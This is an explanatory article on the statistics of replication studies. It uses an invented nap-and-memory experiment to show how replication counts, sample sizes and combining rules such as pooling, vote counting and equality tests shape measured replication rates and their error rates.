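# How the number of replications per study changes measured reproducibility

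## Replications, verdicts and the two ways a verdict can be wrong

A replication is a new test of a published finding with independent data. Researchers in psychology, economics and several other fields now run replications in bulk. A replication project picks a set of published findings, tests them again, gives each a verdict (it replicated, or it did not) and reports the share that replicated, called the replication rate. Scientists and newspapers quote these rates as a measure of a field's health, but each rate is the product of a statistical procedure. Schauer, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Statistical Methods for Aggregate Patterns of Replication Failure*, argue that interpreting a failure rate requires knowing what the project meant by failure and how accurate its methods were. That depends partly on whether the project chose at the start to test each finding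 once or many times, in many laboratories or many runs of a program.

### New data, not the same data

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "reproducibility" for rerunning the original analysis on the original data, and "replicability" for collecting new data to see whether the finding turns up again. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) follows the same convention and places a third check, robustness, between the two. Robustness is tested by applying a different but equally defensible analysis to the same data.

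The two checks call for different statistics. Hedges points out in *The Statistics of Replication* that repeating a fixed calculation on the same data either gives the same number or does not. Two separate datasets give two estimates, each with its own error, so the estimates will differ even when the quantity they estimate is the same. A replication therefore always needs statistical inference, and that inference can be wrong. A finding can also pass either check and fail the other, as a small table in FORRT's *Understanding Replications and Reproductions* shows.

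The subject here is the second check, the one with new data. "Measured reproducibility" means the replication rate, a loose sense that psychologists often use. Usage is inconsistent. The Center for Open Science acknowledges that its "Reproducibility projects" collected new data, and *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) uses "reproducibility" for agreement between a study and its replications, and "replicability" for whether a study is described well enough for others to repeat it. In machine learning, researchers often all use the same public data set, so the new evidence comes from a fresh attempt to build the published system, or from a fresh training run with a different seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. Such attempts count as replications too, because their outcomes vary.

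### One small experiment

This section explains the statistics with an invented example. A psychologist wants to know whether a short nap helps people remember a list of 40 words. Of 100 volunteers, 50 nap and 50 stay awake, and then everyone writes down as many words as they can. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 5 words. The nappers recall 2.5 more words on average, and the psychologist publishes the result.

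That difference of 2.5 words is the study's estimate of the effect size. Because experiments use different scales, researchers usually divide the difference by the standard deviation, which gives 0.5 here. The true effect, which nobody ever observes, is the average difference the psychologist would find with an unlimited supply of volunteers.

The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true effect because of who happened to take part. For two groups of equal size, it is the standard deviation times √(2/n), where n is the number of people in each group. Here it is 5 × √(2/50) = 1 word. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

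A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 0.5 to 4.5 words. If many teams ran the experiment and each calculated its own interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect.

A significance test starts from the assumption that naps do nothing. The p-value is the probability, on that assumption, of data at least as extreme as the data observed. For an estimate 2.5 standard errors from zero, it is about 0.012. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, which happens when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Lytsy (2018) notes in *P in the right place* that this practice merges two schools. Ronald Fisher read the p-value as an informal index of evidence against the hypothesis of no effect. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson cared about how often a fixed decision rule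 would err over many uses. Replication verdicts have error rates in Neyman and Pearson's sense, which describe the rule and don't give the probability that any particular finding is true.

Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a stated size. Suppose that naps really do help, by 2 words. New experiments with 100 volunteers will then produce estimates scattered around 2, with a standard error of 1, and only those above 1.96 will be significant and positive. That is barely more than half of them. Schauer and colleagues give the general formula. With θ for the true effect, SE for the standard error and Φ(x) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below x, the chance of a significant result is

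1 − Φ(1.96 − θ/SE) + Φ(−1.96 − θ/SE).

For θ = 2 and SE = 1, the power is 0.52 with 100 volunteers. It rises to 0.81 with 200 volunteers and 0.98 with 400. When θ is zero, the formula returns 0.05, the significance level. The calculated power depends on the effect size the replication's planners assume. With 100 volunteers, it would have been 0.71 if the true effect had been the published 2.5 words.

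### From data to a verdict

A second team repeats the nap experiment with 100 new volunteers. To decide whether the replication succeeded, the team needs a success criterion. Under the most familiar one, as Heyard and colleagues define it, a replication succeeds if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. For the nap study, the nappers must beat the others by more than 1.96 words.

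This criterion is disputed. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, note that it is simple and fits many kinds of statistical model, but that it forces a binary answer and ignores how precise the estimate is. Hedges objects more strongly that if two studies agree whenever both conclude that an effect is positive, then effects of 0.01 and 1,000,000 count as the same result. The National Academies suggest that replication may be a matter of degree. Lakens (2026), in *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, defends the significance test on the grounds that the original claim entered the literature through a decision rule with known error rates, so a replication should test the same claim on new data under the same rule. One of the main purposes of a replication, on this view, is to find out whether the original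 result was a fluke. In *How to analyze a replication study*, Lakens and co-authors add that replicators should also test whether the size of the effect differs meaningfully from the original estimate. The dispute makes little difference to a project's headline rate, which is a count of yes-or-no verdicts and therefore includes any errors in them.

A verdict can be wrong in two ways. If naps do nothing, the second team may still draw a sample in which the nappers come out more than 1.96 words ahead by chance. The verdict "replicated" is then a false success, or type I error. Its probability is 2.5% rather than the usual 5% because half of the significant results that chance produces point the wrong way and fail the criterion. If naps do help, by 2 words, the team may by chance draw a sample in which the nappers' lead is below the threshold. The verdict "not replicated" is then a false failure,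 or type II error, and its probability is one minus the power.

| True effect of the nap | Verdict "replicated" | Verdict "not replicated" |
|---|---|---|
| None | False success: 2.5% | Correct: 97.5% |
| 2 words | Correct: 52% | False failure: 48% |

In the bottom row, the effect is real and the second team did everything properly, but the verdict is still about as likely to be wrong as right.

Each row of the table adds up to 100%, because each error rate is calculated given whether the effect is real. Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2021), in *How best to quantify replication success?*, define error rates this way in their computer simulation of original studies and replications. They drew real effects from a distribution centred on half a standard deviation, and spurious ones from a very narrow distribution around zero, since negligible effects in real life may not be exactly zero.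 Because they knew which effects were real, they could mark every verdict right or wrong.

A real project cannot check its verdicts against the truth, because it has only the original result to compare them with. A replication that disagrees with the original may still be right. Suppose the first psychologist's 2.5 words were pure luck. A second team that finds nothing is then right to contradict the publication, and one that confirms it by luck commits a false success. Lytsy expects any large set of replications to contain both original findings that were false and replications that missed real effects. Two teams can also disagree without either having made a mistake. Hedges calculates that if two studies of the same real effect each have a power of 80%, they reach the same conclusion about significance only 68% of the time (both find the effect 64% of the time and both miss it 4% of the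 time).

Some papers define these terms differently. Muradchanian and colleagues describe earlier work by Schauer and Hedges in which "replicated" means that the effects in the two studies are compatible, for instance similar in size. By that standard, two studies of a useless nap do replicate, since both have a true effect of zero. Schauer and Hedges also count false successes as a share of all success verdicts. The table above shows them as a share of all tests of effects that do not exist, and converting one figure into the other requires knowing how many of the tested findings were true.

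### Two ways to spend the effort

In a single-replication project, each finding gets one new test. The organisers choose perhaps 100 published findings and divide them among teams. Each team obtains or rebuilds the original materials, settles on a sample size, collects its data and reports one result. The best-known example is the Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project in psychology. McShane, Tackett and colleagues call this design "many phenomena, one study" in *Large-Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research*. Testing 100 findings can cover a fair part of a discipline, but each verdict depends on a single sample, and a team with an unlucky sample has no second one to compare it with.

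A multi-laboratory project instead tests one finding, or a handful, in dozens of laboratories with a shared protocol, as in the first Many Labs project. Each finding then has dozens of estimates, which the organisers can combine into one before testing it (pooling) or test separately and tally (vote counting). McShane and colleagues prefer this design, in part because only repeated tests of the same finding can show heterogeneity, real variation in an effect from one site to another. They also concede that coordinating so many laboratories takes vast resources, so the project covers few findings and reveals little about a whole field. Mixed designs also exist, and Heyard and colleagues list "many phenomena, many studies" as a separate type.

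### Participants, repeats and findings

"A large replication project" can mean at least three things, because there are three numbers that a project can make large. One is the number of participants in each replication. Another is the number of replications of each finding, or repeats, for which the symbol here is k. The last is the number of findings in the project. Suppose that an organiser can recruit 10,000 volunteers in all:

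| Findings | Repeats per finding (k) | Participants per repeat | Participants per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 2,500 |

All three plans are replication efforts with 10,000 participants, but they divide those people differently. The first and third each run 100 experiments, all as small as the nap study. The second and third each use 2,500 people per finding, but the second tests them all in one laboratory, while the third spreads them over 25.

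Hedges and Schauer and colleagues include the original study in k, so a finding with one replication has k = 2 in their papers and k = 1 here. Machine learning has rough counterparts for all three numbers: the test examples used to score a run, the runs or independent attempts for each published result, and the papers a project takes on.

An organiser with a fixed budget can raise one of these three numbers only by lowering another. In the nap study, adding participants to a single replication made false failures less common. It is less obvious whether 25 small replications would prevent as many false failures as one replication 25 times the size, or whether they would change the risk of a false success. It is also less obvious how testing more findings affects the replication rate if each verdict is still as unreliable as before.

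## What a single replication can decide

A project that replicates a finding once has two estimates of the effect, the original and the new one. Researchers who want to know whether there is an effect at all test the new estimate against zero. Those who want to know whether the effect is as large as it was in the original study test whether the two estimates differ. The choice of criterion can greatly change the success rate. *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026) cites a project whose success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen measures.

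Significance tests and equality tests have different null hypotheses, the assumptions that the data may lead researchers to reject. In a significance test, the null is that there is no effect, so wrongly rejecting it produces a false success. In an equality test, the null is that both studies have the same true effect. Wrongly rejecting it, a type I error, means declaring a failure when the finding did replicate, while a type II error means missing a real difference between the studies.

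A small replication therefore tends to fail a significance test and pass an equality test. Suppose the second team repeats the nap experiment with only eight volunteers, which gives a standard error of 3.5 words. If naps add 2 words, the team has an 8% chance of a significant result. But if naps added 2 words in the first laboratory and do nothing in the second, an equality test would miss the difference more than 90% of the time, and the team would wrongly report a successful replication.

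### Testing for an effect

Suppose an original result only just reached p = 0.05, so its estimate lies 1.96 standard errors above zero. Assume, generously, that the true effect equals this estimate. Replications of the same size will then produce estimates scattered evenly around 1.96 standard errors, which is also the threshold for significance, so half of them will fall short of it. The statistician Steven Goodman pointed this out in 1992.

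Micheloud and Held (2021), in *Power Calculations for Replication Studies*, give a formula that covers other cases. Let t be the original estimate divided by its standard error, and c the replication's sample size divided by the original's. If the original estimate is exactly right, the chance of a significant replication is

Φ(√c × t − 1.96).

With t = 1.96 and c = 1, this is Φ(0), or 50%. For the nap study, t is 2.5, so the power is again 71% with another 100 volunteers, and 94% with 200. Micheloud and Held object that these figures ignore the uncertainty of the original estimate. They prefer to average the power over all the true effects that are plausible given the original data, which means dividing the expression in the brackets by √(1 + c). The nap figures then drop to 65% and 82%. The figure for a borderline result stays at 50%, because the original estimate is as likely to be too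 high as too low.

Goodman took the modest figure as a sign that p-values overstate the evidence. Senn (2002), in *A comment on replication, p-values and evidence*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects that conclusion. He argues that if a result at p = 0.05 were almost sure to repeat, an anticipated second result would be nearly as good evidence as an actual one. He also points out that a long series of trials in which half were significant would be convincing evidence that a treatment works. That seems right, and it counts against the usual reading of a single failed replication, because a test that fails half the time even when the finding is sound is poor evidence about it.

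### Why the original estimate is usually too large

Journals prefer significant results, which inflates published estimates. Suppose naps really add only 1 word. Experiments with 100 volunteers will give estimates scattered around 1, with a standard error of 1, and 17% of them will be significant and positive. The average lead in those significant experiments is 2.5 words, the same as the psychologist published. A second team that trusted the published figure would calculate 71% power for its own 100-person replication, when the real power is 17%.

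This exaggeration is called the winner's curse. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that the relative exaggeration grows as power falls. Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, calculates how it affects replications. With 20 people per group and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, significant studies report an average effect of 0.78. If original studies have 50% power, replications designed to have 80% power based on the published effects have only 51%.

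Removing the preference for significant results would not entirely solve the problem. Vu (2023) shows that the usual way of setting power would still make a project's replication rate fall short of its target, because power cannot exceed 100%. Suppose naps add 2.8 words, and a replicator chooses the sample that would give 80% power if the original estimate were correct. An original estimate one word too high leads to a small sample with a true power of 54%, while an estimate one word too low leads to a large sample with 99% power. The average of the two is 77%, because the overestimate lowers power by 26 percentage points and the underestimate raises it by only 19.

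In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) estimated how often published findings would survive a replication of the original size in three literatures that large replication projects had already examined. Using only the original studies, they inferred the distribution of true effects in each field, correcting for the selective publication of significant results. They then averaged the power of a same-size replication over the true effects that could have produced a given p-value.

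| Original result | Experimental economics | Psychology | Experimental social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| p = 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |

These are well below the 50% expected if the original estimate were exactly right. Vu and Faridani checked their method by predicting the outcomes of 70 replications, this time using the replicators' real sample sizes. On average it did slightly better than prediction markets in which academics had bet on the same outcomes, although the markets did better on the social science studies. The method does not account for questionable research practices or differences between laboratories, so its success suggests that neither is needed to explain why so many replications are not statistically significant.

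Vu and Faridani also show that selective publication does not alter the chance that a result with p = 0.05 will replicate, even though it fills journals with lucky results. An editor who prints significant findings and rejects the rest changes how many results with each p-value appear, but not the true effects behind the results at p = 0.05. Vu and Faridani attribute the low chances of replication to low power in the original studies, whose samples were small for the size of the true effects. In large economics data sets they find higher chances at p = 0.05: 34% for randomised trials and between 43% and 50% for studies of observational data, which typically have much larger samples.

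### How large a single replication should be

One remedy is to plan for a smaller effect than the published one. Micheloud and Held suggest multiplying the original estimate by a factor between 0 and 1, based on earlier replications in the field. The Social Science Replication Project, which retested 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, planned its first attempts to have 90% power for an effect 75% as large as the original. If an attempt failed, the project planned to try again with enough power for an effect 50% as large. For the nap study, this would mean about 300 volunteers at first and about 670 more if the first attempt failed.

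Simonsohn (2016), in *The 90x75x50 heuristic*, criticised that plan for basing the new sample size on a noisy estimate. For an original study with 50 people per group and 50% power, the rule requires an average of 133 per group, with a standard deviation of 50 that comes entirely from variation in the original estimates. Replicating a false finding also takes about 12 times as many participants as the original study, most of them in second attempts to detect effects that the first attempt had usually already ruled out.

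In *Small telescopes* (2015), Simonsohn instead proposes using 2.5 times the original sample, whatever the original estimate was. He also defines failure differently. A replication that misses significance may simply have been too noisy, so to declare a failure, the replicator must show that the effect is too small for the original study to have had a fair chance of detecting it. Simonsohn sets the threshold at the effect that would have given the original study 33% power. If the replication shows that the effect is smaller than that, the original finding was probably due to chance.

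In the nap example, an effect of 1.52 words would have given the original experiment 33% power. A replication with 250 volunteers has a standard error of 0.63 words. To conclude at the 5% level that the effect is below 1.52 words, the team needs an estimate under 1.52 − 1.645 × 0.63, or 0.48 words. If naps have no effect, the team will get such an estimate 78% of the time, close to the 80% for which Simonsohn designed the rule. An estimate between 0.48 words and the threshold for significance is inconclusive. The table compares this replication with one of the original size.

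| Volunteers | True effect | Significant | Inconclusive | Too small to have been detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 2.5% | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| 100 | 2 words | 51.6% | 46.7% | 1.7% |
| 250 | None | 2.5% | 19.9% | 77.6% |
| 250 | 2 words | 88.5% | 10.7% | 0.8% |

Allowing an inconclusive verdict prevents most false failures, even at the original sample size. The stricter definition of failure lowers the chance of wrongly counting a replication of a real 2-word effect as a failure from 48%, under the plain significance test, to less than 2%. However, nearly half of such replications are then inconclusive, and a project that counts only successes and failures has no category for them. The larger sample makes inconclusive results less common. In much larger replications, an effect can be both significant and too small for the original study to have detected, which *Performing Small-Telescopes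 Analysis by Resampling* treats as a mixed result.

### Testing whether two effects are equal

Significance in the replication leaves open whether the effect has kept its size. The standard test for that comes from meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that combines studies. Call the two estimates T1 and T2, and their variances (the squares of their standard errors) v1 and v2. The studies are independent, so the variance of the difference T1 − T2 is v1 + v2. Dividing the squared difference by its variance gives

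Q = (T1 − T2)² / (v1 + v2).

If the true effects are equal, Q exceeds 3.84 (1.96²) only 5% of the time, so a researcher who sees a larger value concludes that the effects differ.

Two estimates can differ by a surprising amount and still pass the equality test. In the nap study, both variances are 1 if the replication has 100 volunteers, so the estimates must differ by at least 1.96 × √2, or 2.77 words, for the difference to be significant. Nappers led by 2.5 words in the original, so a replication in which nappers and non-nappers did equally well would fail the significance test but pass the equality test, with Q = 3.1. The replication would contradict the original only if its nappers did worse than its non-nappers.

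Hedges and Schauer (2019), in *More Than One Replication Study Is Needed for Unambiguous Tests of Replication*, show that this weakness is general. With θ1 and θ2 for the true effects, the power of the test depends on a single quantity,

λ = (θ1 − θ2)² / (v1 + v2).

They begin with the most lenient standard they consider defensible, which counts the second effect as a replication if it has the same sign as the first. The test of whether the two effects are equal then has to detect a difference about as large as θ1, the original effect, because that is the difference when the second effect is zero. The power of this test depends on θ1²/(v1 + v2), where v1 and v2 are the sampling variances of the two estimates. The power of the original study's test against zero depends on θ1²/v1, which is larger, so the equality test must have less power than the original study had.

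An original study has 80% power when its true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, which makes θ1²/v1 equal to 7.85. A replication of the same size doubles the denominator and cuts λ to 3.92. Its square root, 1.98, is barely above the threshold of 1.96, so the equality test has 51% power. If the original study has 90% power, the equality test has 63%. For the equality test to reach the conventional 80%, the original study needs 98% power, which Hedges and Schauer describe as unusual in medicine and the social sciences.

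A stricter definition of replication makes failures harder to detect, because it counts smaller differences as failures. If a drop of half in the effect counts as a failure, λ shrinks to a quarter. With an original study at 80% power, even a replication of unlimited size would then detect such a drop only 29% of the time.

The analysis so far has used agreement between the effects as the null hypothesis, so failing to reject it does not show that the effects agree. Hedges and Schauer also work out a test that can show agreement. Its null hypothesis is that the effects differ by at least some stated amount, and the researcher declares a replication only if Q is small enough to reject that. If the original study had 80% power and the replication is the same size, the test succeeds only about 32% of the time, even when the two effects are identical and the researcher would tolerate a difference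 as large as the original effect. Doubling the replication's sample size leaves the figure below 50%.

Inflated original estimates also raise the equality test's false positive rate. If naps add 1 word in both laboratories but only significant original results are published, the test will wrongly indicate a difference about 12% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. Replicators can correct the original estimate for this bias, but the corrected estimate is less precise, so v1 grows and power falls further.

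Hedges and Schauer argue that no other unbiased test of the same hypothesis is more powerful, and that Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior beliefs, are limited by the same lack of information. For example, with two studies that each have 80% power, identical true effects, and a prior that carries a tenth as much information as the data, the 95% interval for the difference still includes a difference as large as the effect itself more than 45% of the time.

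### The limit that the original study sets

A larger replication reduces v2, and one with unlimited participants would bring it to zero. The denominator of λ would then be v1, and the power of the equality test would reach its maximum, which is the power of the original study. Suppose an infinite replication of the nap experiment showed that the true effect in the second laboratory was exactly 1 word. The original estimate would still be 2.5 words with a standard error of 1. A gap of 1.5 standard errors is not unusual, and no amount of new data can show whether the effect was larger in the first laboratory or its sample overestimated the effect by chance.

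Repeating the experiment in many laboratories raises the power of the equality test only up to a limit. Averaging the repeats and comparing the average with the original is mathematically the same as running one big replication. If the original had 80% power and each repeat is the same size as the original, one repeat gives the test 51% power, ten give 76% and 25 give 78%. More repeats bring the power closer to 80% but never above it. Hedges and Schauer conclude that extra studies can raise the power further only if researchers instead test whether all the studies agree with one another, treating the original as one of the group rather than as the standard for the rest.

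The significance test has no such ceiling, because it doesn't use the original estimate. If naps add 2 words, enough new volunteers will make a significant result practically certain, whether they come from one laboratory or several. More data can therefore settle whether naps help, but may never settle whether the first psychologist measured the benefit correctly.

### Criteria compared where the truth is known

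Some criteria combine the two questions. *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (Held, 2019) proposes a "sceptical p-value". Calculating it involves finding how sceptical of large effects someone would have to be to find the original result unconvincing, then measuring how strongly the replication data conflict with that scepticism. The sceptical p-value is always larger than the p-value of either study, and it rises when the replication's effect shrinks relative to the original. In Held's example, an original effect of 0.57 (p = 0.0005) and a replication effect of 0.33 (p = 0.046) give a sceptical p-value of 0.083, so the replication does not succeed at the 5% level even though both studies are significant.

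Muradchanian and colleagues compared such rules directly in a simulation. They drew 20,000 real and 20,000 spurious effects and simulated an original study of each, with 25, 50, 75 or 100 participants. They then applied five levels of publication bias, from publishing every original study to publishing only the significant ones. They replicated each published study once, with twice as many participants. The table shows the results for the two extremes of publication bias. A Bayes factor is the ratio of how well the data fit an effect to how well they fit no effect, and the researchers counted any value above 1 as a success.

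| Criterion | False successes, all originals published | Real effects confirmed, all originals published | False successes, only significant originals | Real effects confirmed, only significant originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | 2.8% | 95.4% | 6.2% | 97.9% |
| Small telescopes | 24% | 98.8% | 51.7% | 99.9% |
| Meta-analysis with the original | 5.9% | 97.6% | 40.5% | 99.8% |
| Bayes factor | 2% | 95.2% | 5.2% | 97.7% |
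| Replication Bayes factor | – | – | 9.8% | 97.6% |
| Bayesian meta-analysis with the original | 3.7% | 97.3% | 29.4% | 99.7% |
| Sceptical p-value | 0.3% | 89.1% | 4.7% | 97.9% |

The replication Bayes factor compares the hypothesis of no effect with that of an effect like the one in the original study, and works only when the original result was significant. The two meta-analytic criteria combine the original estimate with the new one, so when every original study was selected for its success, chance inflation in the original estimates biases the combined results. The plain significance test uses only the direction of the original estimate, so it is much less vulnerable to this bias.

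The small telescopes method performed poorly in large part because of how Muradchanian and colleagues scored it. They counted a replication as a success whenever it failed to show that the effect was undetectably small. Simonsohn would call many of these cases uninformative. The replications were also only twice the size of the originals, short of the recommended 2.5 times. The simulation does show how the method performs when a project counts inconclusive results as successes.

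The high rates of confirmation call for similar caution. The real effects averaged half a standard deviation. Each study compared a single group's mean with zero, so even the smallest replication, with 50 participants, had a standard error of only 0.14 standard deviations. A typical real effect was therefore at least 3.5 standard errors from zero. The nap replication is a much harder case because its true effect is only 2 standard errors from zero.

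### How much one verdict should change a reader's mind

Vu and Faridani estimate how much a single replication should change belief in a result. They call an effect "near-null" if a replication as large as the original study would have less than a 5% chance of finding it significant in the right direction. In experimental economics, a result with p = 0.05 has a 16% probability of being near-null before anyone repeats it. A successful replication of the same size lowers that probability to 2%, while an unsuccessful one raises it only to 21%.

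A failed replication changes the probability that an effect is near-null less than a successful one does, because failures are common. Replications of near-null effects fail at least 95% of the time, but replications of all economics results at p = 0.05 fail 75% of the time, so a failure raises the probability by a factor of only about 1.3. A success is rare when the effect is near-null, so it lowers the probability much more. In experimental social science, where Vu and Faridani put the starting probability at 76%, a failure raises it to 82% and a success lowers it to 21%. They recommend that replicators use the largest sample they can afford, since a failure is more informative when the replication has more power.

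## How several replications are turned into one verdict

Suppose that 25 laboratories repeat the nap experiment, each with 100 volunteers, and that naps really do add 2 words. Each laboratory has a 52% chance of a significant result, so about 13 will report a success and about 12 a failure. The verdict then depends on how the organisers combine the 25 results. If they average the estimates and test the average, they will almost certainly declare that the finding replicated. If they require success in every laboratory, they will almost certainly declare that it did not. If they require success in at least half, there is a 56% chance that they will declare that it replicated.

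Now suppose naps do nothing. Testing the average of the 25 results gives a false success 2.5% of the time, as in a single replication. Accepting a success in any one of the 25 laboratories does so 47% of the time. The error rates of a set of 25 replications therefore depend on the rule for combining them.

The calculations below assume that the true effect is the same in every laboratory. If it varies between laboratories, some of the results change, especially those for pooling.

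### Four rules and their error rates

Let p be the chance that a single repeat is significant in the original direction. If there is no effect, p is 2.5%. If the effect is real, p is the power of one repeat. For k independent repeats of equal size, four common rules give these chances of a success:

| Rule | Chance of the verdict "replicated" |
|---|---|
| Pool the estimates and test the result | Φ(√k × θ/SE − 1.96) |
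| Any repeat significant | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ |
| All repeats significant | pᵏ |
| At least half of the repeats significant | The sum of C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ over every whole number j from k/2 to k |

Here θ is the true effect, SE is the standard error of one repeat, and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j repeats out of k.

Pooling usually means taking a weighted average of the estimates. Each estimate's weight is one divided by its variance, so precise studies count for more, and the variance of the result is one divided by the sum of the weights. Statisticians call this a fixed-effect meta-analysis. When all the replications are the same size, the result is a plain average with a standard error of SE/√k. For 25 nap experiments, that is 1/√25, or 0.2 words, the same as for a single experiment with 2,500 volunteers. If naps work equally well everywhere, pooling 25 small replications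 therefore prevents as many false failures as running one replication 25 times the size.

The next table applies the formulas to replications with 80% power. With a single replication, all four rules have a false-success rate of 2.5% and confirm 80% of real effects.

| Rule | False successes, k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | Real effects confirmed, k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool and test | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 97.7% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
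| Any | 4.9% | 7.3% | 11.9% | 96.0% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| All | 0.06% | 0.002% | under 0.001% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.8% |
| At least half | 4.9% | 0.18% | 0.015% | 96.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% |

Only pooling raises power while keeping the false-success rate fixed. It uses a single test, so the chance of a lucky result in the right direction stays at 2.5%, while the extra data make the estimate more precise.

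Under the "any" rule, each additional repeat makes a false positive more likely. After 36 repeats, a nap that has no effect has a 60% chance of passing. Few organisers would adopt this rule openly, but researchers follow it when they repeat an experiment until it works, and machine learning teams follow it when they report only the best of several training runs.

The "all" rule, which requires every replication to succeed, makes the opposite error. It produces almost no false successes, but three well-powered replications of a real effect will all succeed only about half the time. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only six of 166 associations studied at least three times had replicated consistently. If every one of those associations had been real and been tested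 in three studies with 30% power, only four or five would have succeeded in all three. The survey's count may well reflect many false findings, but requiring weak studies to agree would produce a similar count even if every finding were true.

The error rates of the "at least half" rule rise and fall as k changes. With two repeats, one success is enough, so the rule is identical to "any" and has a false-success rate of 4.9%. With three, it requires two successes, and the rate drops to 0.18%. With four, two successes are still enough, and the rate doubles to 0.36%. A project that applies this rule to findings with different numbers of repeats therefore holds them to different standards.

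### When more votes make the verdict worse

A majority vote is reliable only if each replication is right more often than not. Suppose each replication has 30% power, which is not unusual when replicators have based their sample sizes on an inflated original estimate. The table compares a majority vote with pooling as the number of replications, k, increases. Every k is odd, so "at least half" and "a majority" mean the same thing.

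| Repeats (k) | Real effects confirmed by majority vote | Real effects confirmed by pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 70% |
| 5 | 16% | 89% |
| 9 | 10% | 99% |
| 25 | 2% | over 99.9% |

If each laboratory has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, the share that succeed approaches 30% as laboratories are added, and the chance that more than half succeed approaches zero. A majority rule therefore becomes more likely to declare the effect a failure as evidence for it accumulates. Hedges and Olkin identified this defect in 1980 in *Vote Counting Methods in Research Synthesis*, when reviewers often summarised a literature by counting its significant results.

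A majority vote improves with more repeats only if each repeat has more than 50% power, and even then it may improve very slowly. The nap experiment with 100 volunteers has just over 50% power, and going from one laboratory to 25 raises the chance of a correct verdict only from 52% to 56%. Pooling the data from just three laboratories raises it to 93%.

Counting votes works badly because it reduces each estimate to a yes or a no. Suppose three laboratories find that nappers lead by 1.5, 1.7 and 1.8 words. None of these leads reaches the 1.96 words needed for significance, so the vote is three to none against the finding. But the average lead is 1.67 words with a standard error of 0.58, which is 2.9 standard errors from zero (p = 0.004). The three results agree closely and together are good evidence that naps help. The textbook section *Why vote-counting is bad* gives a similar example, in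 which three studies all have estimates around −0.3 to −0.4. Only the largest study is significant, so a count makes the evidence look inconsistent, even though one of the "failures" found a bigger effect than the "success".

A vote can also mislead in the other direction. If two laboratories find that the nappers lead by 2 words and a third finds that they trail by 1.5, the finding passes the vote two to one. The average lead is only 0.83 words, or 1.4 standard errors, so the finding fails the pooled test.

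Counting votes has two advantages over pooling estimates. A single laboratory that mislabels its groups or miscodes its data can shift a pooled estimate substantially, but it has only one vote. Reviewers can also count votes when the reports give only the direction or significance of each result. Neither advantage applies to most replication projects, because the organisers have all the estimates and can check the unusual ones.

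Some of the difference between the rules comes from how strict they are rather than from lost information. An organiser can give every rule the same 2.5% false-success rate by changing the threshold for each repeat. With three repeats, the "any" rule then needs at least one estimate 2.39 standard errors or more above zero, "at least half" needs two above 1.31, and "all" needs three above 0.55. If each repeat would have 80% power at the usual threshold, the adjusted rules confirm 96.0%, 98.7% and 96.4% of real effects, while pooling confirms 99.8%. Adjusting the threshold therefore makes voting much more reliable, but the organiser has to recalculate it for each number of repeats, and voting still misses several times as many real effects as pooling.

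### One large study or two small ones

In a 2018 blog post, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop asked whether it is better to run one large study or two of half the size when the total number of participants is fixed. To answer this for the nap experiment using the formulas, suppose a team can recruit 200 volunteers and naps add 2 words.

| Design and rule | False successes | Real effect confirmed |
|---|---|---|
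| One study of 200 | 2.5% | 81% |
| Two studies of 100, pooled | 2.5% | 81% |
| Two studies of 100, either significant | 4.9% | 77% |
| Two studies of 100, both significant | 0.06% | 27% |

Splitting the sample makes no difference if the team pools the results. Counting the replication as a success when either study succeeds produces more false successes and confirms fewer real effects than pooling. Requiring both studies to succeed is a far stricter test than most people have in mind when they ask for a result to be "shown twice". To have an 80% chance of passing it, the team would need about 515 volunteers in total, compared with about 200 for a single study with the same power.

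The two-study design will also often produce results that seem to conflict, since exactly one study is significant half the time. The main statistical reason to split the sample is to look for heterogeneity, but two studies are too few to show much of it.

### From a record of results to a probability

Moonesinghe and colleagues calculated how likely a finding is to be true when several of the teams testing it get significant results. They extended an argument by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who had shown that at least one significant result is weaker evidence for a hypothesis when more teams have tested it.

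Let R be the odds that the effect is real before any of the studies, and let B(p, r, n) be the chance of at least r significant results in n studies when each has a chance p. With α for the significance level and 1 − β for the power, the probability that the effect is real, given at least r significant results, is

R × B(1 − β, r, n) / [R × B(1 − β, r, n) + B(α, r, n)].

Moonesinghe and colleagues set α at 5%. If the prior odds are 1 to 10 and ten studies each have 80% power, the formula gives a 20% probability that the association is real after at least one success and 90% after at least three. With fifty studies, the probability after at least one success is only half as high, because some study is almost bound to succeed by luck. Reaching 70% then takes six successes, compared with three when there are ten studies. If the prior odds are 1 to 10,000, as they were for many candidate associations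 in genetics at the time, at least three successes in ten studies leave the probability below 1%, and reaching 70% takes at least eight.

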